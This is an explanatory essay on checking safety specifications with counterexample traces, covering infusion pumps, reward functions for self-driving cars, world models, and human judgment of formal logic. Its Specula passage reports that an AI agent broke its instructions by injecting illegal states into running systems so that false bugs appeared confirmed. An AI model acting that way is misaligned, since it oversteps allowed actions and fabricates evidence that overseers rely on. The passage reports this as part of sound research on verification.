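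The weakness comes from averaging over everyone the robot meets. If it never hits anyone else, the bound lets it hit wheelchair users at the following rates:

| Trips on which it meets a wheelchair user | Highest permitted collision rate on those trips |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 100% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 10% | 1% |

Test drives could easily miss this. If trips are independent, 1,000 of them have a 61% chance of including no wheelchair user, and the robot's record is then spotless. The engineers can repair the specification by setting a separate bound for trips with wheelchair users. They then have to decide which other groups need their own bound.

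*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees of this kind for AI systems. In this approach, a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification or a bound on the probability of violating it. The specification may use a probabilistic temporal logic, as engineers already do for collision avoidance in robotics. The paper says the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The wheelchair example suggests that the deliberation would have to cover both the total risk and how people share it.

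The choice of world model can also decide whether the robot passes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that where human behavior is hard to predict, the model could list possible behaviors without assigning probabilities, and the verifier would have to establish the guarantee for every one. If the model treats meeting a wheelchair user this way, the verifier has to consider a trip on which the robot is certain to meet one. The robot's collision rate on that trip is 1, so it fails the 0.001 bound it satisfied before. The reviewer should therefore choose the model of the surroundings herself and accept only the model of the robot from the critic.

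Errors in the world model also weaken the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each of *n* steps, a system that provably meets its specification in the model meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. For a trip of 1,000 steps and an error probability of one in a million per step, this bound is about 0.999, and the remaining 0.001 is as large as the whole collision allowance.

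### Requirements that compare runs

A bank might require that two loan applicants with the same finances get the same decision, whatever their sex. A trace of one woman's refusal cannot show whether the bank meets this requirement, because that depends on what would have happened to a man with the same finances. Clarkson and Schneider named such requirements hyperproperties. A hyperproperty permits or forbids whole sets of traces, where each set contains every trace that some system can produce. Dalrymple and colleagues include hyperproperties among the things a safety specification might need to express.

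Two traces are often enough to show that such a specification is too strong. Suppose a secrecy specification requires a login screen to look the same to the user in any two runs that differ only in the stored password. The user types "tiger" in both runs. The login succeeds in the run where the stored password is "tiger" and fails in the run where it is "lion". The checker confirms that only the stored password differed at the start and that the visible results differ. The specification therefore forbids any system that can produce both runs, which includes every working login screen. The engineers need to change the specification to let the screen reveal whether a guess was right.

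Showing that a specification of this kind is too weak takes more, because the critic has to present a system in which no pair of runs is forbidden. Suppose a different secrecy requirement compares only runs that finish. A program with a one-bit secret stops if the bit is 0 and loops forever if it is 1. These are its only two runs, and only one finishes, so there is no pair to compare. The specification therefore permits the program, even though anyone who watches whether it stops learns the secret.

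Comparing two finished runs takes a single pass through both, but a log of 1,000 runs contains 499,500 pairs. To cover every run of a program, a verifier can analyze two copies side by side, which turns a system with 1,000 states into one with up to a million. For some hyperproperties, even a complete log isn't enough. For example, a secrecy requirement for a system that makes random choices might demand that for every run with one secret, some run with the other secret looks the same. The matching run might be possible but never have occurred, so proving a violation requires analyzing the system itself.

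Comparing two runs can also help in reviewing an ordinary contract. *SpecAgent* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes contracts for C functions and then looks for weak ones. Its completeness probe builds a small test that calls a function twice with the same arguments, and the verifier tries to prove from the contract alone that the two results are equal. The proof can't succeed with a contract like the one for Cowbell Packing, because one call could return 0 and the other 7, which are both at least zero. The probe needs only a run of the verifier, without a reference program or a collection of test cases.

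The result still needs interpretation. The contract for finding 4 in the list 1, 4, 4, 6 rightly permits two answers, so the probe would flag it. The proof may also fail because the solver stopped without reaching an answer. A contract that always requires the answer 0 passes the probe, whatever the function was meant to compute. Ma and colleagues use a language model to judge from the verifier's output whether the contract needs strengthening.

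### Reward functions

Developers often describe what they want from a learning system with a reward function, which gives the system points at each step. The score of a trajectory, a record of what the system did and what happened, is the sum of its points. A reward function ranks trajectories but doesn't forbid any of them, so a critic can show that the function ranks two trajectories in the wrong order, but not that it permits a bad one.

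*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applies this test to published reward functions for self-driving cars. In one trajectory the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. Both scores could be estimated for nine of the reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash the higher score.

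For example, suppose a complete trip earns 100 points and a crash loses 20. A car that crashes halfway gets 50 − 20 = 30 points, and a parked car gets 0. The check is to add up the points and compare the totals. People also find it much easier to judge which of two trajectories is better than to give each a consistent score, so the question of intent is often easier too.

A reward function can rank this pair correctly and still be dangerous. If the developers raise the cost of a crash to 1,050 points, the car that crashes halfway gets −1,000 and the parked car wins. To find out how much risk the reward function now accepts, the paper uses an indifference point. This is the probability *p* of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score:

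score(parked) = *p* × score(success) + (1 − *p*) × score(crash)

With these numbers, 0 = 100*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*), so *p* is 10/11. A car that completes more than ten trips for every crash scores better than one that stays parked. If each trip is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway through, the two cars score equally at one crash every 105 km.

None of the nine published reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17, by the authors' rough estimate. The strictest would favor driving even for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

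A wrongly ranked pair doesn't by itself show that a trained system will behave badly. With scores of 100 for success, 30 for a crash and 0 for parking, a car that can drive perfectly will complete its trips. The wrong ranking matters for a car that can't drive perfectly, because it scores higher by crashing than by parking. Once a system has learned a bad behavior, such as driving in circles to collect points for progress, *Reward (Mis)design* recommends changing its trajectory just enough to remove that behavior and comparing the two scores. If the original scores higher, the reward function probably has a loophole.

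Developers might defend a lenient crash penalty by arguing that a severe one would teach the car to stay parked, so it would never get any practice. The paper suggests starting with a better driver, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value during training. It also found that at least 13 of the 19 publications it surveyed included rewards meant to guide learning. It examined eight of these closely, and none explicitly separated those rewards from the rewards for what the developers wanted. If a developer responds to a wrongly ranked pair by saying that the reward was only a training aid, the reviewer still needs to see the reward function that expresses the real goal.

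## What a permitted trace means in the world, and whether it could happen

The checker treats *stopped* only as a name, so someone has to connect it to a pump and find out whether a real pump in a hospital could produce the trace.

### What makes "stopped" true

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, calls this connection a designation. It pairs a formal term with an ordinary-language rule for recognizing when the term applies. In one of his examples, *Mother(x, y)*, the rule "x is the mother of y" leaves the reader unsure about stepmothers and adoptive mothers, so "x is the genetic mother of y" is better. Jackson accepts that no such rule is perfect, but it has to be good enough for the world in which the system will operate.

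The engineers could define *stopped* as "the motor is off" or "no drug is entering the patient". These can differ in practice, because gravity can pull drug through the line when a clamp fails. In *Intravenous Medication Administration*, a talk for the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, Jamison (2018) warned that infusion pumps cannot detect uncontrolled flow. Some pumps have an alarm for this danger, but it shows only that the mechanism meant to prevent free flow isn't properly engaged.

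A reader who takes *stopped* literally could miss both free flow and a trickle at the "Keep Vein Open" rate. Suppose an alarm sounds, the motor stops, and the drug keeps flowing by gravity until the nurse arrives. The trace of this run would look exactly like what the engineers wanted.

Errors of this kind have contributed to serious accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. Jackson explains that the indicator showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve, and he argues that an explicit designation would have made the mistake harder to make. In 1993 a plane ran off the runway at Warsaw after its brakes failed for nine seconds. According to the textbook *Software Engineering* (section *Reliability requirements*), the braking system had not recognized that the plane had landed,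 and the inquiry found that the software had followed its specification. In a trace of that landing, a variable for "on the ground" would have been false while the wheels were on the runway.

A learned classifier makes the choice of designation harder. Suppose the delivery robot that can't detect wheelchairs has the rule *G(person → halted)*, and a camera with a trained classifier sets *person*. If *person* means "the classifier reports a person", then *person* is false throughout a collision with a wheelchair user. The formula permits the collision, which looks like driving down an empty street in the trace. If *person* means that somebody is there, the formula forbids the collision, but the robot's log can't supply the value. Somebody has to label the video, and people make mistakes too. With an unreliable classifier, the engineers can't have a variable that a program fills in and that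 also means what they care about. The same problem would arise with a variable such as *harmful* in a specification for a chatbot, although Jackson's examples are lifts, telephones and stock control.

Traces taken from logs need particular care, because a search for odd events also finds the errors of whatever recorded them. Suppose a critic wants to show that trace B really happens, and searches the logs of 10,000 alarms for an acknowledgement in the same step. Nurses did this 10 times. The recorder also logs a button press that never happened in 1% of the other cases, which adds about 100. The checker correctly confirms that the formula permits all 110, but about ten in every eleven are recording errors. (If the pump itself reads the same faulty signal, those 100 are the worst cases, because the pump ran through an alarm that nobody had acknowledged.)

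Writing down the recognition rule turns an argument about words into a question that somebody can investigate, although it doesn't remove these errors. Without a written rule, Jackson says, a reader who meets an assertion that seems false adjusts her idea of what the terms mean until the assertion seems true, so she never challenges it. An engineer defending her formula against trace A could do this without noticing, by reading *stopped* in whichever sense makes the trace look harmless.

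### The moon over Thule

On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon. Smith (1985) uses the incident in *The Limits of Correctness* to argue that a proof of correctness would not have prevented the false alarm.

Smith starts from the fact that designers build a system around a model of the world. The model has to leave most things out, since nobody could reason with one that included everything. The designers write both the specification and the program in the model's terms. A proof shows that these two descriptions agree, so Smith thinks computer scientists should call the result "relative consistency" instead of correctness. But the program acts on the world, and the proof doesn't show whether the model resembles the world. Smith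 says that no theory of that relationship exists.

The argument applies to a checker's verdict as much as to a proof. If the designers at Thule had written a formal specification, its variables would probably have described radar echoes and alerts. A trace with a strong echo followed by an alert would have satisfied it and looked right. A critic limited to those variables could not have submitted a trace that mentioned the moon.

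The main reply to Smith is that people can test models, and he accepts much of this. A robot arm reaching for a wheel can use force sensors to check whether the wheel's position matches the position in its model, and people usually trust programs because they have worked in practice for a long time. He worries about systems that nobody can try out, such as a defense against a full nuclear attack. He doesn't think simulation solves the problem, because engineers build the simulation from the same kind of model.

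Ladkin takes the reply further in *Limiting Program Verification* (1996). He argues that if designers had access to the world only through models, they could never tell whether a model resembled anything, and models would be pointless. So designers must be able to compare a model with the world, and then they can sometimes describe the relevant facts directly. He concludes that some systems, such as those that do purely mathematical calculations, can have requirements that are provably right. But he concedes Smith's point for the early-warning system and for a machine that dispenses drugs to patients, which is roughly what an infusion pump is.

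Smith seems right about what a proof covers, but there may still be plenty of evidence about a relationship that nobody can prove. The station at Thule was new when it raised the alarm, and because the moon rises often, a trial period in which nobody relied on the warnings would probably have exposed the error. Testing is much less effective for rare events, which are often what concerns a critic looking for faults in a safety specification.

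### Assumptions that remove a trace

Even when everyone agrees on what the variables mean, a trace may depend on something that never happens. Engineers can deal with this by adding an environment assumption. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) describes assumptions as defining the scope in which the system should behave correctly. Guarantees define correct behavior within that scope.

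In Jackson's version of this division, the pump's requirement is that no drug enters the patient between an alarm and its acknowledgement, and its specification is that the motor stays off during that time. The requirement follows from the specification only with a third statement, that no drug flows when the motor is off. If a failed clamp lets the drug flow freely, that statement is false, and the pump can meet its specification while the requirement fails.

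Trace B needs an acknowledgement at the very step when the alarm starts. The engineers can rule this out by assuming

G(¬alarm → X(alarm → ¬ack))

which means that whenever no alarm is sounding, an alarm that begins at the next step gets no acknowledgement at that step. (An alarm at step 0 needs an extra clause.) The checker can evaluate this formula on trace B with the same labelling method as before, and finds that the trace breaks the assumption at step 1. If the assumption is true of the hospital, trace B can't happen.

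Specifications usually combine the two parts as *assumption → guarantee*. A trace that breaks the assumption satisfies this formula whatever the pump does. A critic could therefore submit many traces in which a nurse does something impossible and the pump behaves badly, and the checker would correctly confirm that the formula permits them. To show that the specification is too weak, a trace has to satisfy both the assumption and the guarantee, so the checker should report a separate verdict for each.

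An assumption can also rule out too many traces. The one about acknowledgements excludes trace B, but a jammed acknowledge button produces the same pattern, so the engineers would miss that fault too. Trace C, in which nobody ever answers the alarm, can lead to a more tempting mistake. The engineers might keep the original formula, with *U*, and assume that a nurse acknowledges every alarm within ten steps. In trace D, an alarm sounds at step 1 and the pump stops, but nobody has acknowledged the alarm by step 11. At step 12 the pump starts again, and it ignores every alarm from then on.

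| Trace | Assumption that it breaks | Formula alone | Assumption → formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | no acknowledgement at the first step of an alarm | permitted | permitted |
| C | acknowledgement within ten steps | forbidden | permitted |
| D | acknowledgement within ten steps | forbidden | permitted |

The engineers meant to permit trace C, but the combined formula also permits trace D. Verification doesn't catch the mistake, because a pump that behaves perfectly until a nurse is late, then ignores alarms from that point on, satisfies the formula on every input.

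Assuming only that a nurse *eventually* comes would be safer. A nurse might still arrive however long the pump has waited, so no wait is long enough to show that the assumption has failed, and the pump has to stay stopped. But this assumption is a liveness property, so no log can refute it, whereas a single alarm left unanswered until step 12 would refute the ten-step version. Replacing *U* with *W* avoids the problem, because the resulting formula permits trace C and forbids trace D without any assumption about nurses.

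A system may also make an assumption false by its own actions. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) warns that a system can satisfy *assumption → guarantee* by forcing the environment to break the assumption. To rule this out, *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) accepts only assumptions that the system can't falsify. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes a way to compute the positions from which the system could falsify an assumption. A tool that did this would find nothing wrong with the pump, because it relies on the engineers to specify who controls each signal, and their specification treats *ack* as an input that the nurse controls. In the hospital, though, a pump that locked its own acknowledge button would break the ten-step assumption.

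Once the engineers write an assumption down, a program can check whether a trace satisfies it, but whether the assumption is true depends on what happens in the hospital. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* recommends skepticism about assumptions wherever a component interacts physically with its environment. Jackson adds that installing a machine can change the environment, and that changes in human habits are especially hard to predict. Nurses who used to reach every alarm within ten steps might slow down once they learn that the pump stops by itself.

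Engineers can't write down every assumption either. Smith imagines a contract for a refrigerator that must stay between 3 and 6 degrees. A customer could complain that it fails when he puts a running toaster inside, turns it upside down or unplugs it. The refrigerator wouldn't be to blame, but nobody would have listed all these cases in advance. A critic that searches for permitted traces will keep finding unwritten assumptions like these, and "that would never happen" is often a fair answer. The reviewer should still ask the engineers to write the new assumption down, so that somebody can compare it with the hospital's records and look for a trace D.

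### Testing a model against running code

Whether a trace could happen is easiest to settle when the system already exists. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this for databases and other software that does many things at once. AI agents read the code and write a model of it in TLA+, a language that describes a system by its variables and the actions that change them. The agents also write properties that should always hold. A model checker then finds traces of the model that violate these properties. Such a trace reveals a bug only if the real program can do the same thing.

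Cheng and colleagues found that models written by AI systems frequently allow states that the real system never reaches and leave out important behavior. The team's SIGOPS article, *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* (2026), gives an example of each from Claude Sonnet's model of ZooKeeper, a system that coordinates groups of servers. When a server changes its vote in a leader election, ZooKeeper overwrites the old vote. The model kept both, so it could count votes that no longer existed. When a message arrives from a later election round, ZooKeeper updates its own round number and then processes the message. The model blocked the message, which excluded a state that real servers enter in every round. In the team's benchmark, the latest leading language models scored near 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on agreement with recorded runs and 41% on the required properties.

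Specula first records real runs and checks that the model allows every recorded step. This exposes behavior missing from the model, but an agent can pass the test by making the model too permissive. For example, if the model lets any server vote for any candidate, every recorded election will replay. Specula therefore also runs the model checker on the repaired model to see whether it now violates properties the protocol should guarantee. In a model of the database Kudu, the agent had let a server overwrite the end of its log with whatever arrived. The recorded run replayed, but the model checker found that a delayed message could erase a committed entry. The correct repair overwrites entries only where they conflict with incoming ones.

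A violation may still come from the model, the property or the code. The last step is to force the real program through the same sequence of events, mainly by adding delays. The agent may not load an illegal state or call the program's private functions. Across 48 systems, 47.5% of the violations that reached this step were real bugs. The agents dismissed another 48.8% with evidence from the system, and used that evidence to repair the model or its properties. So nearly half of these traces didn't reveal bugs, even though the model permitted them. The figures don't separate traces that couldn't happen from traces that broke a mistaken property.

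The replay also needs checking. When the team ran Specula on five systems with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, 39 false bugs reached replay. The agent recognized 33 as false, but for the other six it violated its instructions by injecting illegal states into the running system to make the bug appear. The team saw no such cases with Claude Opus 4.8. A failed replay is also weak evidence that a trace is impossible, since the timing may be hard to reproduce. Recorded runs test only the code they exercise. In one of the SIGOPS runs, a particular lock operation never occurred, so the benchmark had no evidence about that part of the model.

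### When the environment is the larger unknown

Specula can replay a trace because it has the code. It couldn't do so for a pump that nobody has built, and no tool can replay a nurse's night shift. A serious objection to checkable counterexamples is therefore that, in an open-ended setting, most of the doubt concerns the environment, so confirming that a specification permits a trace may settle only the easiest part of the question.

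A formula might allow an AI assistant to pay a bill only after its user approves. A critic submits a trace in which *approved* is true at one step and the assistant pays at the next, and explains that the approval came from a scammer who had taken over the user's account. The checker confirms the trace at once, but it was already obvious that the formula permits payment after approval. The difficult questions are how often scammers take over accounts and whether *approved* should be true when they do. Smith would put this case outside what the computer scientist Terry Winograd called "systematic domains", such as warehouse inventories, where people can list the relevant objects and relationships in advance. The world models that Dalrymple and colleagues propose for AI systems would have to cover many such cases.

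Ladkin offers a partial answer for systems that involve people. Engineers can specify the human's role and guarantee the result if the human keeps to it. He points out that parts of the Airbus A320 flight crew manual have a formal specification. But he agrees that it is harder to ensure that people follow their specification, and a specification of the role of "user" would not bind a scammer.

The better reply is that a confirmed trace shows where the disagreement lies. Once the checker has confirmed the payment trace, the developers can't answer that the formula forbids it. They have to say that *approved* means something else, that the situation can't arise, or that the payment is acceptable. Each answer calls for different evidence. The reviewer would check the first against the code that sets the variable, and the second against records of stolen accounts. Ladkin describes a similar benefit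 from specifications of the form "either the hardware has failed or the program does P". If the program doesn't do P, the owner knows to call a hardware engineer rather than the programmers.

This reply is convincing when the formula is complicated enough that people might misread it, as they often misread *U*. It is much less convincing for the payment rule, where a sentence about stolen accounts would have identified the disagreement just as well. It also doesn't help in a case like the moon at Thule, where the vocabulary has no variable for the cause of the problem.

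Specula's checks took a median of 3.7 hours and $57 per system, including the replays. Finding out how nurses or scammers behave can take months, while an AI critic can produce confirmed traces continuously. A reviewer could reasonably ask the critic to send, with each trace, a list of what the environment has to do at each step and any recorded case in which it did so. She can then investigate the traces that need only a late nurse before those that need three unlikely failures in the same minute.

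## How people judge whether a behavior is unintended

Suppose the hospital's records show that trace B happens. The alarm sounds, a nurse acknowledges it in the same step, and the pump keeps running. Even though the checker has confirmed that the formula permits this and everyone agrees on what the variables mean, somebody still has to decide whether the engineers want the pump to behave this way.

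A program can decide whether a behavior is unintended only if someone has already written the intent in a formal language. If the engineers also had the formula G(alarm → stopped), the checker could report that trace B violates it. But someone would then have to judge whether the second formula is right. It may be wrong too, since it forbids the pump from running while an alarm is sounding, even after a nurse has acknowledged the alarm. Comparing the two formulas is still useful, because if they disagree about a trace, at least one of them doesn't match the intent, and a person has to decide which.

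### Judging a whole formula

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people a harder task than judging a trace. The specifications were in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL that can also compare numbers and set time limits. Each one constrained how the blue team could move in a game of capture the flag on a grid. Blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red agents. Participants saw a starting map and a specification, then chose one of three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins, some plan that meets it loses, or no plan can meet it.

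The average score over 30 questions was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications were valid, so somebody who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about ones that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. The 13 participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong, so a reviewer can learn little from an expert's confidence.

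Presenting the formulas differently didn't clearly help either. Questions showed the formula itself, an indented English version or a decision tree. People preferred the English version, but the study found no significant difference in accuracy.

These participants had to judge formulas, which meant considering every plan a formula allows. Judging a single trace does not require this. The game also set their intent, which was for blue to win. So the low scores show how hard it is to find a gap between a specification and an intent even when the intent is clear.

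A follow-up experiment tested whether people do better if they have to work through examples. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, recruited 55 people for a similar game with only two answers, valid and invalid, so guessing would score 50%. The control group just answered. Everyone else first had to produce either three trajectories that met the specification and won, to answer "valid", or one that met the specification and lost, to answer "invalid". For some of them, a program also checked whether each trajectory met the specification.

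The control group scored 62%. People who produced trajectories scored 66% without the checking program and 67% with it. These differences are well within what chance would produce. But the statistical comparison covered only about 45 people, so it could easily have missed a real benefit of ten points. The scoring also slightly disadvantaged the people who had the program, because anyone who gave up on finding a trajectory got no credit for a correct guess.

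Counterexamples could still help. Hurley and colleagues' participants had to find the losing trajectory themselves, whereas an AI critic would have given it to them, and they would only have had to notice that blue loses. The two experiments suggest that people are bad at this search, which a critic can do for them. Neither experiment measures how well people judge a finished counterexample when the intent is less clear than "blue should win".

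### Judging one trace

Besides the translation exercises, Greenman and colleagues showed people an LTL formula and a short trace in their surveys, and asked whether the trace satisfied the formula. The table gives the share of wrong answers. For the trace questions, the share comes from adding up the misconceptions that the researchers counted.

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
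|---|---|---|---|
| Does this trace satisfy the formula? | 12% | 3% | 14% |
| Translate a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Translate English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

People made fewer mistakes with traces, but the comparison favors traces because those questions were yes-or-no, and guessing gets about half of such questions right. Greenman and colleagues also warn that a small change to a trace might change the answers.

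The most common mistake was again reading *U* as the weak until, which accounted for 29 of the 64 errors in the largest group. A checker removes this kind of error, so the reviewer only has to compare the trace with what she wants. That should be easier than the survey task, but the survey didn't test it.

One mistake in translating formulas into English suggests how a trace might help. The formula requires that whenever a red light is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the step after that. Eight answers were that the light blinks forever, but the formula also permits a light that never comes on. Greenman and colleagues think people might have avoided the error if the question had also asked for one trace that satisfies the formula and one that doesn't. Hurley and colleagues' participants had to do something similar and gained little, which is a reason for doubt. Showing people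 a trace in which the light never comes on would probably work better than relying on them to think of it.

Some evidence suggests that people can convey a rule through examples. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), 27 people taught a robot to set a table, using a method in which the robot takes an active part in its training. All of them succeeded, meaning the robot never set the table wrongly in the tests, but its final belief about the rule had a median similarity of only 0.83 to the true formula. The researchers had also told each person which task to teach, so again nobody had to work out what they wanted.

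### Choosing which trace to show

A requirement in English often has several formal readings, and the right trace can separate them. Suppose two things about the pump are unclear: whether it must stop even if the acknowledgement comes at once, and whether the specification should require an acknowledgement to come eventually. That gives four candidate formulas:

| Candidate | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C |
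|---|---|---|---|
| G(alarm → (stopped U ack)) | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| G(alarm → (stopped W ack)) | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| G(alarm → (stopped ∧ (stopped U ack))) | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| G(alarm → (stopped ∧ (stopped W ack))) | permitted | forbidden | permitted |

An engineer who rejects trace B and accepts trace C has chosen the last formula without reading any of the formulas. Each answer removes half of the remaining candidates, so *n* candidates need about log₂ *n* answers. An older method compares candidates two at a time and may need up to *n* − 1 answers.

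*Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) describes ARTEMIS, a tool built around this idea. A language model splits a requirement into phrases and proposes several translations of each phrase into structured English, a restricted language whose sentences convert to LTL by fixed rules. The user confirms that the split hasn't lost or added anything. For each phrase, the tool then looks for a trace that about half of the candidate translations permit, asks the user to accept or reject it, and drops the candidates that are inconsistent with the answer.

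One of their examples is a requirement that an autopilot "shall latch an autopilot pullup" when the aircraft exceeds certain limits. The wording doesn't specify when the pull-up starts or how long it lasts, and the language model proposed nine readings. Three traces are enough to pick one of them. Each trace involves only the pull-up variable, because the tool handles the rest of the requirement separately.

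Mendoza and colleagues report that ARTEMIS is 1.57 times as accurate as the best earlier method and reduces validation effort by a factor of up to 10.83. Neither result involved real users. The accuracy result covers the translation into structured English, before any trace appears. Accuracy here means how often ten attempts by Gemini 2.5 Flash included at least one formula that experts considered plausible. With GPT-4.1, ARTEMIS was 1.43 times as accurate.

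The effort figure is the number of traces the user had to judge. A program played the user, accepting or rejecting each trace by checking it against an expert's formula. The factor of 10.83 comes from the most favorable case. On average, ARTEMIS needed 1.74 times fewer traces than LTLTalk, a tool that compares candidates in pairs, and 2.52 times fewer for requirements with more than ten candidates. The largest number of traces for any one requirement was 93 with LTLTalk and 11 with ARTEMIS. An engineer would probably refuse to judge 93 traces but might tolerate 11. We still don't know how long those 11 would take her or how many she would get wrong.

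One wrong answer from her would eliminate the right formula. If she has a 5% chance of misjudging each trace, and her errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 11 traces is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%. Asking fewer questions reduces this risk but also leaves fewer answers that could expose a contradiction. A cautious reviewer could use some of the saved effort to repeat questions.

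The researchers also added the experts' formulas to each list of candidates, so the test always included a right answer. On its own, the language model failed to produce a plausible formula within 1,000 attempts for 14% of the requirements. In those cases, a user could answer every question correctly and still end up with a wrong formula.

A tool that only separates candidate formulas would never show trace A, because all four pump formulas permit it and asking about it wouldn't narrow the list. Yet trace A, in which the patient gets no drug, is the most serious fault of the three. A critic that searches for unwanted behavior can find faults that every candidate shares.

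Traces chosen to distinguish between candidate formulas are much more useful than random ones. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a program that learns a formula by asking a teacher to label traces on which its current guess disagrees with a rival formula. Its thorough version found all 36 target formulas, some from among five million candidates. It needed fewer than seven questions on average after ten initial examples, although the teacher was again a program.

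Another version, which compared its current formula with only three alternatives in each round, sometimes stopped too early with a wrong formula. In simulated settings such as a taxi and an office, 60 random runs exposed only 3 of 135 such errors. The undetected formulas disagreed with the right one on at most 0.2% of runs. An engineer who watched 60 random runs of her pump would usually see nothing wrong and would probably feel reassured.

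### Deciding on seeing the case

These tools assume the user already knows whether a behavior is intended. Roy and Huang state this assumption and leave experiments with human users and unreliable labels to future work. But the engineers may never have thought about trace B, and seeing it may prompt them to form a view.

Suppose an engineer accepts trace B because she imagines a nurse at the bedside. Later she sees a log from a pump with a jammed acknowledge button and decides she should have rejected the trace. She read it correctly the first time, but she now knows more about what she wants. A tool like ARTEMIS would have dropped both stricter formulas after her first answer, and no later answer would bring them back.

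Reviewers can guard against this by keeping the discarded candidates and showing the earliest traces again at the end. If an answer changes, the reviewer should ask why. If the engineer misread the trace the first time, the second answer replaces the first. If she has since learned something about the environment, such as that buttons jam, she may also need to recheck other traces she accepted.

More troublingly, the critic may shape the intent it is supposed to test. Engineers who see ten traces with jammed buttons will probably ask for a stricter pump than engineers who see ten traces in which a false alarm interrupts an urgently needed drug. This could happen even if every trace in both sets were real and the checker confirmed them all.

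So a critic that submits trace B as a fault should also have to show the downside of the repair. The stricter formula forbids some runs that the current one permits, and the critic could describe the one the engineers would most want to keep. For the pump, this might be a run in which a nurse silences a false alarm immediately and the pump keeps delivering a drug the patient urgently needs. The engineer can then choose between two rules instead of reacting to one frightening case. Siu and colleagues similarly suggest asking people which of several specifications is valid, since asking about one at a time invites approval.

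### When stakeholders disagree

Even people who have made up their minds may want different things. For three of their five sets of requirements, Mendoza and colleagues asked three domain experts to list as many reasonable readings as they could. One requirement for a medical ventilator had 64, and one from aviation had 20. Six independent yes-or-no ambiguities are enough to produce 64 readings, so the count doesn't mean that 64 engineers would each want something different. But it does mean that two competent people could easily start from the same sentence and reach different formulas. The ARTEMIS test would count both as correct, because it accepted any reading that the experts found plausible.

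Much simpler sentences cause the same trouble. Greenman and colleagues gave people a sentence saying that a blue light "will turn on", meaning that it is on now or later. Some students took it to mean that the light is off now and comes on later. The team accepted this reading as reasonable and put such answers in a separate category, which contained 18 answers in the largest group. After they reworded some questions, only one answer from the 29 researchers they tested fell into it.

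Rewording can resolve a disagreement when people want the same thing but have understood the sentence differently. It may not help with trace B, because two engineers can understand each other and still disagree about how the pump should behave.

A trace can at least show how far the disagreement extends. If the two engineers judge the traces separately and differ only on B, they know they agree on everything else the questions covered. They need to answer before talking to each other, because otherwise the more senior one may settle the matter without anyone noticing that they disagreed.

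Someone responsible for the pump has to settle any disagreement that remains. A vote isn't an obvious way to do it, because the engineers in the room may be neither the nurses who would have to restart the pump nor the patients who would bear the risk of an overdose. Until there is a decision, a reviewer should record trace B as undecided, not as a fault. After that, the team can keep trace B as a test so that nobody has to repeat the argument when the formula next changes.

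The same procedure could work for a specification of how an AI assistant should behave, but the experiments here used games, lights, a table and engineering requirements. An assistant may serve millions of people, and nobody will ask most of them, so deciding whose answers count would be much harder.

### The story that comes with the trace

A critic will usually explain its trace in words. Here are two explanations of trace B:

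- The acknowledge button has jammed, and the pump runs straight through the alarm.
- A nurse at the bedside responds at once, and the patient's treatment continues without interruption.

Most people would reject the behavior in the first explanation, and many would accept the one in the second, but the checker confirms the same trace for both. The pump's vocabulary has no variable for a jammed button or for where the nurse is standing, so each explanation adds a cause that the trace doesn't contain. An engineer who reads only the explanation is still judging prose, and she may trust it more than she should because the checker confirmed the trace.

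**Fixed templates** are the easiest remedy. The engineers write one phrase for each value of each variable, and a program assembles the description: "Step 1: the alarm is sounding. The pump is running. The system registers an acknowledgement." The program can't add a nurse who isn't in the trace or leave out a step that weakens the critic's case. But if the engineers wrongly describe *stopped* as "no drug is flowing", every description that uses the phrase will repeat the error.

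Familiar words can also mislead. Students in Greenman and colleagues' second survey used a language in which *after* means "at the next step". Some misunderstood it, and renaming the operator *next_state* appears to have helped. In ARTEMIS's structured English, "upon" a condition means when it first becomes true, while "whenever" means every time it is true, a difference not every reader would expect.

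Siu and colleagues' indented English was also a mechanical translation, and it didn't measurably improve accuracy. But that result is for formulas, and a trace is easier to translate with a template because the template only has to describe what happened.

**Replay** shows the trace as a picture or an animation. The early version of Greenman and colleagues' survey showed each trace as a row of letters in braces, and 13 of the 57 students gave answers showing that the notation had confused them. Later versions used pictures of lights with arrows between them. People did better in one of those later surveys, but they were researchers rather than students, so the pictures may not be the reason.

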